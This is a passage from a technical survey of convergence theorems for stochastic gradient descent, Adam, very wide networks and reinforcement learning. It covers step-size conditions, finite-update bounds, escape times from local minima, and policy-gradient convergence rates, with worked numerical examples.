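Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had already removed the boundedness assumption in 2000, without using the flow. As Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, the 2000 method requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, so it does not cover a schedule such as n^(−0.4), even when the noise is bounded.

Later theorems also drop the requirement that low-loss parameters form a bounded set. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited*, Louzi (2024) assumes only that the loss has a lower bound and a globally smooth gradient, that the mean squared gradient estimate grows no faster than the loss, and that the step sizes satisfy Robbins–Monro conditions. The loss then converges almost surely and the gradient tends to 0, even if the parameters diverge to infinity. If the loss also tends to infinity in every direction, the parameters stay bounded and approach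 a connected set of stationary points. If there are only countably many stationary points, each run converges to one of them.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonconvex Functions with General Noise Models* (Patel and Zhang, 2021) requires smoothness only within each bounded region and lets the noise grow almost arbitrarily with the parameters. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Patel, Zhang and Tian, 2022) extends this to noise without finite variance. On any run whose parameters stay bounded, the loss converges and the gradient tends to 0. If a run diverges, these assumptions don't determine what happens to the loss.

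Both papers also conclude, too strongly, that every run either converges to a single point or diverges to infinity. Patel and Zhang derive this conclusion from the false claim that a run can leave any fixed ball only finitely many times. For a counterexample, let the loss on one example be (x − z)²/2, where z is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. With step size 1/n, SGD makes x(n) the average of the first n tosses. That average converges to 0 but crosses it infinitely often, and at each upward crossing it leaves the ball of radius 1 around −1. This run does converge, but Louzi notes that in general the loss can converge without the parameters converging.

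### A bound for a finite number of updates

None of these theorems gives a number of updates. The standard bound in expectation does, and its proof takes only a few lines. Smoothness implies that for any two points x and y,

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ∇F(x) · (y − x) + (L/2)|y − x|².

Let y be the next iterate, x(n) − η · g(n), where η is a constant step size of at most 1/L. The noise averages zero and has a variance of at most σ², so averaging over it gives

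E F(x(n+1)) ≤ E F(x(n)) − (η/2) · E|∇F(x(n))|² + (L/2)η²σ².

The middle term is the progress from following the gradient and the last term is the damage from noise. If we add up this inequality over T updates, the intermediate losses cancel. The total fall in the expected loss can't exceed the initial gap Δ, which is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. Therefore

average of E|∇F(x(n))|² over the run ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

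Increasing the step size reduces the first term and increases the second. The bound is smallest when η = √(2Δ/(Lσ²T)), where it equals 2√(2ΔLσ²/T). If Δ = L = σ = 1, getting the bound down to 0.0001 takes 8 × 10⁸ updates with a step size of 0.00005. Halving the bound on the gradient's typical size, rather than on its square, takes 16 times as many updates.

This is essentially the bound of Ghadimi and Lan from the previous section, so it applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, not to the final model. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a low loss. For the shallow quadratic loss 0.00005x², the squared gradient at x = 100 is 0.0001, but the excess loss is still 0.5. A run with Δ = 1 would start at about x = 141, where the squared gradient is just 0.0002.

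If the step sizes vary, the same argument bounds a weighted average of the expected squared gradients, with weights proportional to the step sizes, by

(2Δ + Lσ² · Σγ(n)²) / Σγ(n).

Both Robbins–Monro conditions appear in this bound, since the sum in the numerator must stay finite and the sum in the denominator must grow without limit. Meeting them does not guarantee useful speed. For steps of 1/n, the numerator approaches 3.64 (again with Δ = L = σ = 1), but the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of updates. Reducing the bound to 0.0001 would take a number of updates with more than 15,000 digits. Actual runs may do far better than the bound, but a developer who wants a guarantee for a finite run needs to choose the step size to suit the run's length.

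### The assumptions in real training

Smoothness fails even for very small networks. If a model multiplies its input by two weights and has loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the curvature in the direction of w₁ is w₂², which has no upper limit, so no single constant L works everywhere. Patel and colleagues prove the same for a classifier with four weights in sequence and the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer). The variance of its stochastic gradients is also unbounded. Their theorem covers this network but guarantees a vanishing gradient only on runs that stay bounded. For linear networks of any depth, *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) proves that training almost surely stays bounded and converges, without requiring a global smoothness constant.

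Cross-entropy also breaks the assumption that low-loss parameters form a bounded set. For a correctly classified example with one parameter, the loss can be ln(1 + e^(−x)), which falls toward zero as x grows but never reaches it. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as λx²/2, which puts the minimum at a finite x. But the penalty's gradient grows without limit, which violates the bounded-gradient assumption of Mertikopoulos and colleagues. Louzi's theorem covers this one-parameter loss with or without the penalty, but not deeper networks that lack a global smoothness constant.

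Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of the loss can jump too, and the inequality behind the finite bound no longer holds. Ou and colleagues prove an almost-sure rate for the last iterate on non-smooth losses, but only for convex ones.

Heavy-tailed noise interferes less with almost-sure convergence than with bounds in expectation. *Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows that individual runs can still converge to the solution when the expected error of unmodified SGD diverges, if the step sizes suit the noise.

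Training in practice departs from the theorems most in its choice of algorithm. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimisers used to pre-train prominent large language models. Every disclosed optimiser was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon rather than plain SGD, and the Muon models still used AdamW for some of their parameters.

### Adam and momentum

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the parameter by the step size times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how quickly old gradients lose weight in the two averages.

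Dividing by gradient size can make Adam move away from the minimum. In an example from a 2018 paper by Reddi and colleagues, x lies between −1 and 1. One batch of data in three has loss 3x and the other two have loss −x. The average loss is x/3, so the minimum is at −1, and SGD moves towards it on average. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam uses only the current gradient and divides it by its own size, which leaves only the sign. It then takes two steps towards +1 for every step towards −1 and ends near +1, where the average loss is highest. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the minimum.

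In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that in this result the settings are fixed before the problem is chosen, while developers choose settings for a given problem. For a fixed problem, they prove that Adam with step sizes proportional to 1/√n converges if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ < √β₂. How close β₂ must be depends on the problem and the batch size. Adam converges to the stationary points themselves if the noise vanishes there, as it can when a network fits every training example. Otherwise the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of them, even though the steps shrink to zero. The saddle-avoidance argument for SGD needs uniformly exciting noise, which can't vanish at every stationary point, so a developer cannot combine that argument with this guarantee of exact convergence.

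Adam's inexact limit comes from the algorithm as well as the proof. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) uses the ODE method to find that Adam tracks a different vector field from the gradient flow, one whose zeros are typically not stationary points of the loss. Dereich and colleagues study a simple case with shrinking steps and fixed β₁ and β₂, in which the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a data point that takes one of two values. They show that Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are distributed symmetrically.

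Adam without memory, which uses only the sign of each gradient, again shows the reason. If the data point is 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, the expected squared distance is smallest at the mean, 0.1. Sign-only steps go down nine times out of ten and end at the median, 0. Longer memory and larger batches reduce this bias. For large batches, Dereich and colleagues bound it by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M, where M is the batch size. With β₂ = 0.95 and M = 32, this ratio is 1/640. Ignoring constants, the usual error from the step size γ, which is of order √γ, is larger than this unless γ is below about 0.0000024. The final step sizes of GPT-3 (0.000006) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.0000073) were both above this threshold, so the bias may matter little in such runs.

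*Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) gives conditions under which Adam with decreasing steps converges almost surely to the stationary points of the loss. The apparent contradiction with the results above comes from different assumptions about β₁. Developers usually keep β₁ fixed, but such proofs make it approach 1 during training or tie it to the step size, as Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) explain in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*.

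Ibragimov and Jentzen remove that restriction for training without noise, where every update uses the whole data set. Their theorem covers Adam, momentum (which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them) and nine other methods. If the step sizes shrink like n^(−ν), with ν above 3/4 and at most 1, each run that stays bounded converges to a single stationary point. The theorem applies to the last iterate and covers fully connected networks with activation functions such as GELU, but not ReLU. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the bound on the remaining loss gap takes about 32 times as many updates when ν = 0.8, and roughly the square of the number of updates when ν = 1.

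*Stochastic Heavy Ball with Polyak Step Size and Armijo Line Search* (2026) gives an almost-sure result for momentum with noise, using step sizes chosen from measurements made during the run. In a case where the error bound contains no noise term, the gradient at the last iterate tends to 0 almost surely, and the smallest squared gradient so far falls at least as fast as 1/n.

*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves the first convergence rate for the original Adam algorithm on non-smooth losses that holds after a finite number of updates, and the result allows heavy-tailed noise. The proof multiplies each step size by a random number, which developers do not do, and Liu leaves ordinary schedules as an open problem. The guarantee holds in expectation for a running average of the iterates at a randomly chosen time, and it concerns a gradient averaged over nearby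 points. With finite-variance noise, the bound falls like T^(−2/13), where T is the number of updates, so reducing it tenfold takes about three million times as many updates.

### Schedules that end

Published schedules for language models don't shrink the steps to zero at a Robbins–Monro rate. Dereich and colleagues report that GPT-3's step size fell by a factor of 10 from its peak, and DeepSeek-V3's by a factor of 30, before training stopped. Another model in their list kept the same step size throughout. Any finite list of step sizes can be extended to satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions or to violate them, so inspecting a completed run can't show that it met them.

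When the step size falls by a factor of 30 by the end of a schedule, the parameters move about 30 times less per update even if the gradient is unchanged, and the loss curve may flatten as a result. Zhang and colleagues had to measure the gradient itself to tell that their large runs had not reached a stationary point.

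## Constant steps and the time needed to reach a global minimum

A step size that stays constant keeps feeding noise into the parameters. Take the loss x²/2, and suppose that every gradient estimate has noise of variance σ². With a constant step size η, each update multiplies x by 1 − η, which pulls it towards the minimum at 0, and adds a random push of variance η²σ². The two effects balance when the variance of x is

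ησ²/(2 − η).

If σ = 1, x ends up scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23 for η = 0.1 and 0.07 for η = 0.01. In every run x keeps moving, although its distribution over runs converges.

### When a constant-step run can settle

The noise disappears at the minimum if the model can fit every training example exactly. Suppose a model predicts wx from an input x, with loss (wx − y)²/2, and the two training examples are x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 2. Both examples have zero gradient at w = 1, so SGD stays there whichever one it draws. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the error w − 1 by 0.9 or 0.6, so w converges to 1. If the second target is 3 instead of 2, no w fits both examples. The average loss is lowest at w = 1.4, but the two examples' gradients have opposite signs there, so the next update moves w to 1.36 or 1.44.

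An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, prove a more general result. They assume that, in a ball around the starting point, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, the loss stays above some positive level near the ball's edge, and the noise variance shrinks in proportion to the loss. If the initial loss is low enough, a run with a small constant step size stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ. If it stays, its parameters almost surely converge to a single point with zero loss. The proof adds up the chances of leaving the ball at each update, and the sum is finite because the expected loss falls exponentially. If the noise is only assumed to be bounded and the steps shrink, their bound on the loss after n updates falls no faster than 1/n, so the sum can be infinite and the argument fails.

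### Where a long run spends its time

If the noise never vanishes, a run can climb out of any minimum eventually. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, calculate how such a run divides its time. They assume a smooth loss that grows to infinity in every direction, a finite number of connected sets of stationary points, and light-tailed noise that acts in every direction at every point. For small η, the long-run share of time near the i-th set of stationary points is roughly proportional to

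exp(−E(i)/η).

In physics this is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, which gives the probability that a system at temperature η is in a state of energy E(i). A lower temperature concentrates the system in its lowest-energy states, and a smaller step size does the same to SGD. The share of time SGD spends away from all stationary points is exponentially small in 1/η, and for every saddle or local maximum there is some minimum near which SGD spends exponentially more time.

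The energies depend on how hard it is to move between stationary points. Moving downhill requires no noise, and moving uphill is harder when the climb is higher or the noise is weaker. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy of a stationary point is 2/σ² times its loss, plus a constant that is the same for all of them. Suppose σ = 1 and two minima have losses of 0 and 0.1. To leading order, a long run spends about 7 times as long at the better minimum if η = 0.1, 55 times as long if η = 0.05, and nearly 500 million times as long if η = 0.01.

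If the noise varies from place to place, the lowest-energy minimum may not have the lowest loss. For example, suppose a ridge separates two valleys. Valley A lies 1 below the ridge and has noise of variance 4, while valley B lies only 0.4 below it and has noise of variance 0.4. The energy barrier to leaving a valley is twice its depth divided by the variance, which is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.1, a long run spends about three million times as long in B as in A, even though the loss in B is higher by 0.6.

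Azizian and colleagues also consider noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, as earlier experiments found in deep networks. The energy barrier to leaving a minimum then depends on ratios of losses. In one dimension, if the variance equals the loss, the barrier to reaching a loss of 1 is 4.6 from a minimum with loss 0.1 and 13.8 from one with loss 0.001. The barrier grows without limit as the loss at the minimum approaches zero, and a run can stay permanently at a minimum with zero loss.

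None of this certifies anything about a run of fixed length, because a run may take exponentially long to visit the minima in these proportions. The noise assumption also fails for networks with more parameters than training examples, for the same reason as in the saddle-avoidance theorem.

### The waiting time for a global minimum

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how long SGD takes to come within a small distance of a global minimum. If τ is the number of updates until it first does so, then

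E[τ] ≈ exp(E/η),

where the E in the exponent is an energy that depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. They prove upper and lower bounds of exp((E ± ε)/η) for any ε > 0, once η is small enough, although the lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby iterates strongly enough.

Their worked example is a version of the "three-hump camel" function, a standard test loss with two parameters. It has three minima, p1, p3 and p5, with saddles p2 and p4 between them, and p1 is the global minimum. A graph records the possible moves:

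p1 – p2 – p3 – p4 – p5.

With Gaussian noise, the large-deviations action of an uphill move is 2/σ² times the rise in loss, and the action of a downhill move is zero. A run that starts near p3 only has to cross p2 to reach p1, but it may cross p4 first and fall into p5, which is deeper than p3.

A numerical example shows how much such a detour raises the average time. Let σ² = 2, so that a climb of height h takes about exp(h/η) updates, and let the losses at p1 to p5 be 0, 3, 2, 2.5 and 1. With η = 0.1, crossing p2 from p3 takes about 22,000 updates, while crossing p4 takes only about 150, so the run falls into p5 about 150 times before it first crosses p2. Each escape from p5 takes about 3.3 million updates. The total is about 490 million updates, or e²⁰, where the exponent is the height of p2 above p5 divided by η. This agrees with the paper's formula, in which the deepest trap determines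 the expected time even though the direct route avoids it.

A trap can account for most of the average time to reach the global minimum even if few runs fall into it. If we raise p4 to 3.5, only about 1 run in 150 visits p5, but such a run stays there for about 72 billion updates. The mean is still about 490 million updates, although most runs reach the global minimum after about 22,000.

Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on their own function with 500 runs at each of several step sizes. They started each run near p3 and counted the updates until it came within 0.01 of p1. A straight line relating the logarithm of the time to 1/η fitted the data with an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), and a line with the slope the theory predicts had an R² of 0.97. The times clustered in two groups, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour through p5.

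Because η appears in the denominator of the exponent, halving the step size roughly squares the expected waiting time, so a million updates become a trillion. With smaller steps, SGD stays closer to the best minimum once it gets there but takes far longer to arrive.

If a developer knew the mean time, Markov's inequality would guarantee that at least 90% of runs reach the global minimum within ten times that many updates. But the theorem doesn't supply a usable mean for a large network. Estimating it requires knowing the depth of every relevant trap, and an error of 0.1 in E changes the estimate by a factor of 22,000 when η = 0.01. Reaching the minimum once also doesn't guarantee that the run is still there at the final update.

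If the loss has no spurious minima, meaning local minima that are not global, then E is 0 from every starting point and the time needed to reach a global minimum is no longer exponential. Azizian and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, a network has no spurious minima if one of its hidden layers has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

### Very wide networks

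Theorems about very wide networks go further and give a number of updates. Suppose a network has to fit n numerical targets. Write e for the list of its n errors and F = |e|²/2 for the loss. The tangent kernel K is an n-by-n table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's outputs on examples i and j. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

|∇F|² = e · Ke ≥ λ|e|² = 2λF.

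This kind of inequality is called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Wherever λ is positive, the gradient is zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no saddles or spurious minima. With a small enough step size η, gradient descent without noise multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ at each update. If ηλ = 0.001, about 6,900 updates reduce the loss a thousandfold.

The condition has to hold along the whole path of the run. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that a large enough ball around the initial parameters in which the condition holds is sufficient, because the run then converges before it can leave the ball. In a very wide network with a linear output layer, K hardly changes within such a ball, so if λ is positive at the start, it stays positive. The network then behaves almost like a model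 that is linear in its parameters, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. λ can't be positive if there are fewer parameters than targets.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove that SGD brings the training loss of a deep ReLU network below any chosen ε > 0 with high probability, using a step size roughly inversely proportional to the network's width. They assume random Gaussian initial weights, a minimum distance between any two training inputs, and a width larger than some polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of that distance. The number of updates is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows only like log(1/ε). The theorem therefore certifies a low training loss for a run of fixed length, if these conditions hold.

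Those conditions are demanding, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) mentions a 2019 convergence result for SGD that needs a width of order n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 60,000 examples, that is about 3 × 10³³ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. In *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) reduce the required width to n² times the depth, but for 60,000 examples each layer would still need 3.6 billion neurons multiplied by the number of layers.

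A language model may never reach zero loss, however wide it is, because the same opening words can have different continuations in the training data. Liu and colleagues note that even networks with billions of parameters often train on data sets of comparable size, so an exact fit may not exist. They propose a weaker condition that applies only while the loss is above some threshold, and they show that this is enough to prove approximate convergence.

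The guarantees are weaker outside this regime. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows narrow layers alongside wide ones and larger parameter changes, but proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives the first convergence rate for gradient descent on neural networks without any conditions on data, initialisation, depth or width, but this rate is also for convergence to a stationary point. Petit and Poon (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, study networks with infinitely many neurons or attention heads. They prove that if the gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, but they do not prove that it converges.

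### Networks that miss the global minimum

If a network can't fit its target exactly, more width can make it less likely that training finds a global minimum. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss averaged over the whole data distribution. They assume that the inputs have a continuous density that is positive throughout a cube, that the target is a continuous function that no network of the given width represents exactly, and that the initial weights are random in a standard way. The probability that the loss stays above its lowest possible value, however long training lasts, then tends to 1 as the width grows. The theorem covers SGD, momentum and Adam, and does not restrict the step sizes.

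The proof relies on dead neurons, which are ReLU neurons that output 0 for every possible input. A dead neuron doesn't affect the prediction, so all its weights have zero gradient and training never revives it. A network with a dead neuron is in effect a smaller network, and since the fit is imperfect, one more working neuron could improve it. For a single input between 0 and 1 and standard normal initial values, each neuron has a 3/8 chance of starting dead. With ten neurons, more than 99% of runs start with at least one dead neuron. These neurons stay dead at every later update, so the theorem covers a run of any fixed length.

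The theorem keeps the number of inputs fixed while the width grows. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, a neuron with the same kind of initialisation has a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of being dead on the entire cube, so this mechanism would almost never operate at a practical width.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and the loss on a finite data set. The probability of missing the global minimum tends to 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer's width and the depth grow. The result assumes that, with probability tending to 1, the lowest possible training loss remains positive. A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs, so the data set has to grow with the width for this assumption to hold. The theorems about very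 wide networks are compatible with this result because they cover the case where an exact fit exists.

For a network of fixed size, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a weaker result. If the activation function is flat on some interval and the best prediction depends on the input, then with positive probability the loss never approaches its lowest possible value. The theorem doesn't quantify this probability. This can happen because a whole layer may start dead, which leaves the network with a constant output. For networks of limited width, the probability tends to 1 as the depth grows, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For example, a ten-neuron layer that receives only non-negative inputs is certain to be dead if all 110 of its weights and biases are negative. The chance of that is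 about 10⁻³³, though the true chance of a dead layer is higher.

Sometimes the loss has no global minimum. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) constructs a continuous target for a network with two inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and one output. No choice of parameters attains the greatest lower bound of the loss for this target.

The non-convergence theorems don't show that the trained model is bad, because they don't give the size of the gap between its loss and the global minimum. A network with 1,000 neurons, 375 of them dead, may still do as well as the best network with 625 neurons. Jentzen and Riekert point out that SGD may find local minima whose loss approaches the best possible value as the width increases.

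### Several global minima

A theorem that guarantees zero training loss still leaves many models possible. Liu and colleagues explain that when a model with m parameters is fitted to n targets, and m is greater than n, the exact solutions typically form a curved surface of dimension m − n. With a million parameters and 60,000 targets, that surface has 940,000 dimensions and no isolated points.

A model with two weights shows how the starting point can select the solution. Let the prediction be ax + by for inputs x and y, and let every training example have x = y = 1 and target 1. Any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. SGD always changes a and b by the same amount, so their difference never changes. From a = b = 0, training ends at a = b = 0.5, and from a = 3, b = −3 it ends at a = 3.5, b = −2.5. On the new input x = 1, y = 0, the first model predicts 0.5 and the second 3.5. (How perfectly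 fitting networks differ on new inputs is the subject of a later section.)

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies what happens when weights are selected only for low training loss. It considers matrix factorisation, where a model fills in a matrix from some of its entries by representing it as a product of other matrices. Instead of training the model, the procedure draws random weights until a draw fits the data. One theorem covers a two-layer linear model whose correct answer is the zero matrix. It shows that, as the width grows, the draws that fit do no better on the rest of the matrix than a single draw that ignores the data, however low the training loss is required to be. If a trained model of this kind does better, the training algorithm and its starting point must also influence which weights are selected.

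Theorems for very wide networks provide some of this missing information, because they also show that the weights stay close to their initial values. This rules out distant solutions, but the outcome still depends on the random initialisation.

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, minima with the same loss have the same energy, so the long-run distribution doesn't favour one over another. In the one-parameter model from the first section, a long enough run spends half its time near +1, where the model refuses the dangerous request, and half near −1, where it complies. The hump between them has height 1. With noise variance 1 and step size 0.1, crossing it takes about e²⁰ (490 million) updates, so a run of a million updates will most likely end in the valley it first settled in. Halving the step size raises the crossing time to about 2 × 10¹⁷ updates.

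## Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the policy chooses the actions that produce its training data, so a convergence theorem needs conditions on what the policy tries as well as on noise and step sizes. Most theorems model the environment as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the value of a policy from state s is

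V(s) = E[r(0) + β·r(1) + β²·r(2) + …],

where r(t) is the reward at time t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − β), which is 100 for β = 0.99.

### Q-learning with a table

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates q(s, a). After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, it changes one entry:

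q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η · [r + β · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)],

where η is the step size and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges almost surely to Q*(s, a) under four conditions:

- The table has a separate entry for every state and action.
- Training updates every entry infinitely often.
- The step sizes used for each entry satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.
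- Rewards are bounded.

The proof depends on a contraction. If every entry is within 1 of its correct value, then each entry's target, r + β · max q(s′, a′), is on average within β of that entry's correct value. Repeated updates therefore shrink the largest error, apart from noise, and only one table can be a fixed point.

The SGD theorems allow many limits, but here every run converges to the same table. The theorem therefore certifies that the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest entry, eventually becomes optimal. If the best action's value in each state exceeds the next best by 0.1, the greedy policy is optimal once every entry's error is below 0.05. But if refusing and complying with a dangerous request have exactly the same optimal value, small errors in the table determine which one the greedy policy picks.

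The second condition can easily fail. Suppose there is one state, action A gives a reward of 0.5, action B gives a reward of 1, and both entries start at 0. A greedy learner that tries A first will raise A's entry above 0 and never try B. The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a convergence rate for a policy of this kind, which favours actions with high entries but gives every action some minimum probability. With suitable step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared error of the worst entry falls at least as fast as ln(t)/t.

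### Function approximation

A robot with a camera or a model that reads text encounters too many states for a table. Developers instead use a function whose parameters are shared between states, and the contraction argument then no longer holds.

Suppose a model has one weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 ends the episode, and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With β = 0.9, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. An update on state 1 adds 0.8ηw to w, and an update on state 2 subtracts 4ηw. If the two states appear equally often in the data, w shrinks to 0. If state 1 appears more than five times as often, as it might in a stored data set, w grows without limit, even with Robbins–Monro step sizes and unlimited updates on both states. If the values were stored in a table instead, raising the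 entry for state 1 would leave its target unchanged.

*Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) tests two classic counterexamples in which the true values are also all zero. In both, looking four steps ahead restored convergence to the exact answer, and looking fewer steps ahead did not. In the example above, two steps would be enough, because the target for state 1 would then be 0.

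Some theorems cover linear function approximation, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives conditions for convergence when the data come from one fixed policy that tries every action. Liu, Xie and Zhang say that most earlier proofs either modified the algorithm or made strong assumptions, for instance that the policy collecting the data is already close to optimal. They avoid both by collecting data with a suitably randomised version of the policy that the current weights imply. The weights then approach a bounded set, meaning that their expected squared size eventually stays below a constant. This rules out divergence, but the weights may keep moving, and the theorem doesn't certify that the resulting policy performs well.

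Training a neural network can fail to converge even on the easier problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy. Nota and Thomas (2019) note in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that temporal-difference learning, the standard method for this problem, converges with linear features when the data come from the policy itself, but can diverge with nonlinear functions.

### Policy gradients with a softmax table

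Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter θ(s, a) for each state and action, and chooses action a with probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The gradient of its value is

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − β).

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice there. The gradient can therefore be tiny because the policy has little room to improve, but also because it rarely visits s or almost never takes a.

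A bad policy can have an almost zero gradient, so convergence to a stationary point would guarantee little about how good the final policy is. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that the value of every state converges to its optimum if the algorithm has exact gradients, the step size is at most (1 − β)³/8, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The parameters diverge, however, because a softmax policy can choose one action with certainty only as its parameters go to infinity.

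*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adds a convergence rate. A bandit problem has a single state and an immediate reward for each action. In a bandit problem with K actions, a policy that starts with equal probabilities falls short of the best reward by at most 5K²/t after t updates. With ten actions, 50,000 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01. No general bound can shrink faster than 1/t, though the constant could be smaller.

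For other starting points and for problems with many states, the constant grows like 1/c², where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state during the run. In one experiment, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to optimal after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy first shifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

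### A two-action example

Two actions are enough to calculate how long an escape takes. Let p be the probability of the better action and Δ the difference between the two rewards. With exact gradients, the better action's parameter rises at a rate of Δp(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate. If we measure training time τ as the number of updates times the step size, then for small steps

dp/dτ = 2Δ · p²(1 − p)².

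Integrating this from a small starting value p up to one half gives a time of about

1/(2Δp).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 1, that is 500,000, or 5 million updates with a step size of 0.1. For p = 0.01, it is about 54, or 540 updates.

About half of the escape time passes before p has doubled. In the first case, the expected reward rises by only one millionth over the first 2.5 million updates, so a developer who stopped when the reward curve looked flat would keep a policy that almost always takes the worse action. The convergence theorem covers this run, and the policy would eventually have converged to the better action if training had continued.

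### Exponential time

Chains of states can make the delay far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions in each state, and give the algorithm exact gradients, equal initial probabilities and a uniform distribution over starting states. For discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough number of states S, getting the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

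(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − β)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that the paper does not calculate.

The construction contains a chain of key states. Each takes at least roughly T^1.5 updates to learn, where T is the number of updates needed for the key state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if an early state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This is a worst case, and ordinary problems may be much easier. But it shows that no theorem can guarantee a practical training time for every problem of this type, even when the starting conditions are favourable.

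When gradients are exact, the natural policy gradient avoids this problem by rescaling the update so that d(s) and π(a|s) drop out of it. In the two-action example with p = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 1, the escape time falls from 500,000 to about 14. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method gets within ε of the optimal value in at most 2/((1 − β)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states. With β = 0.99, where values can be as high as 100, it takes at most 20,000 updates to get within 1 of the optimal value.

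*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows, however, that the comparison changes when gradients are estimated from sampled actions. A natural policy gradient method with a constant step size can change the policy so much in response to its first few samples that it has a positive probability of choosing the same inferior action forever.

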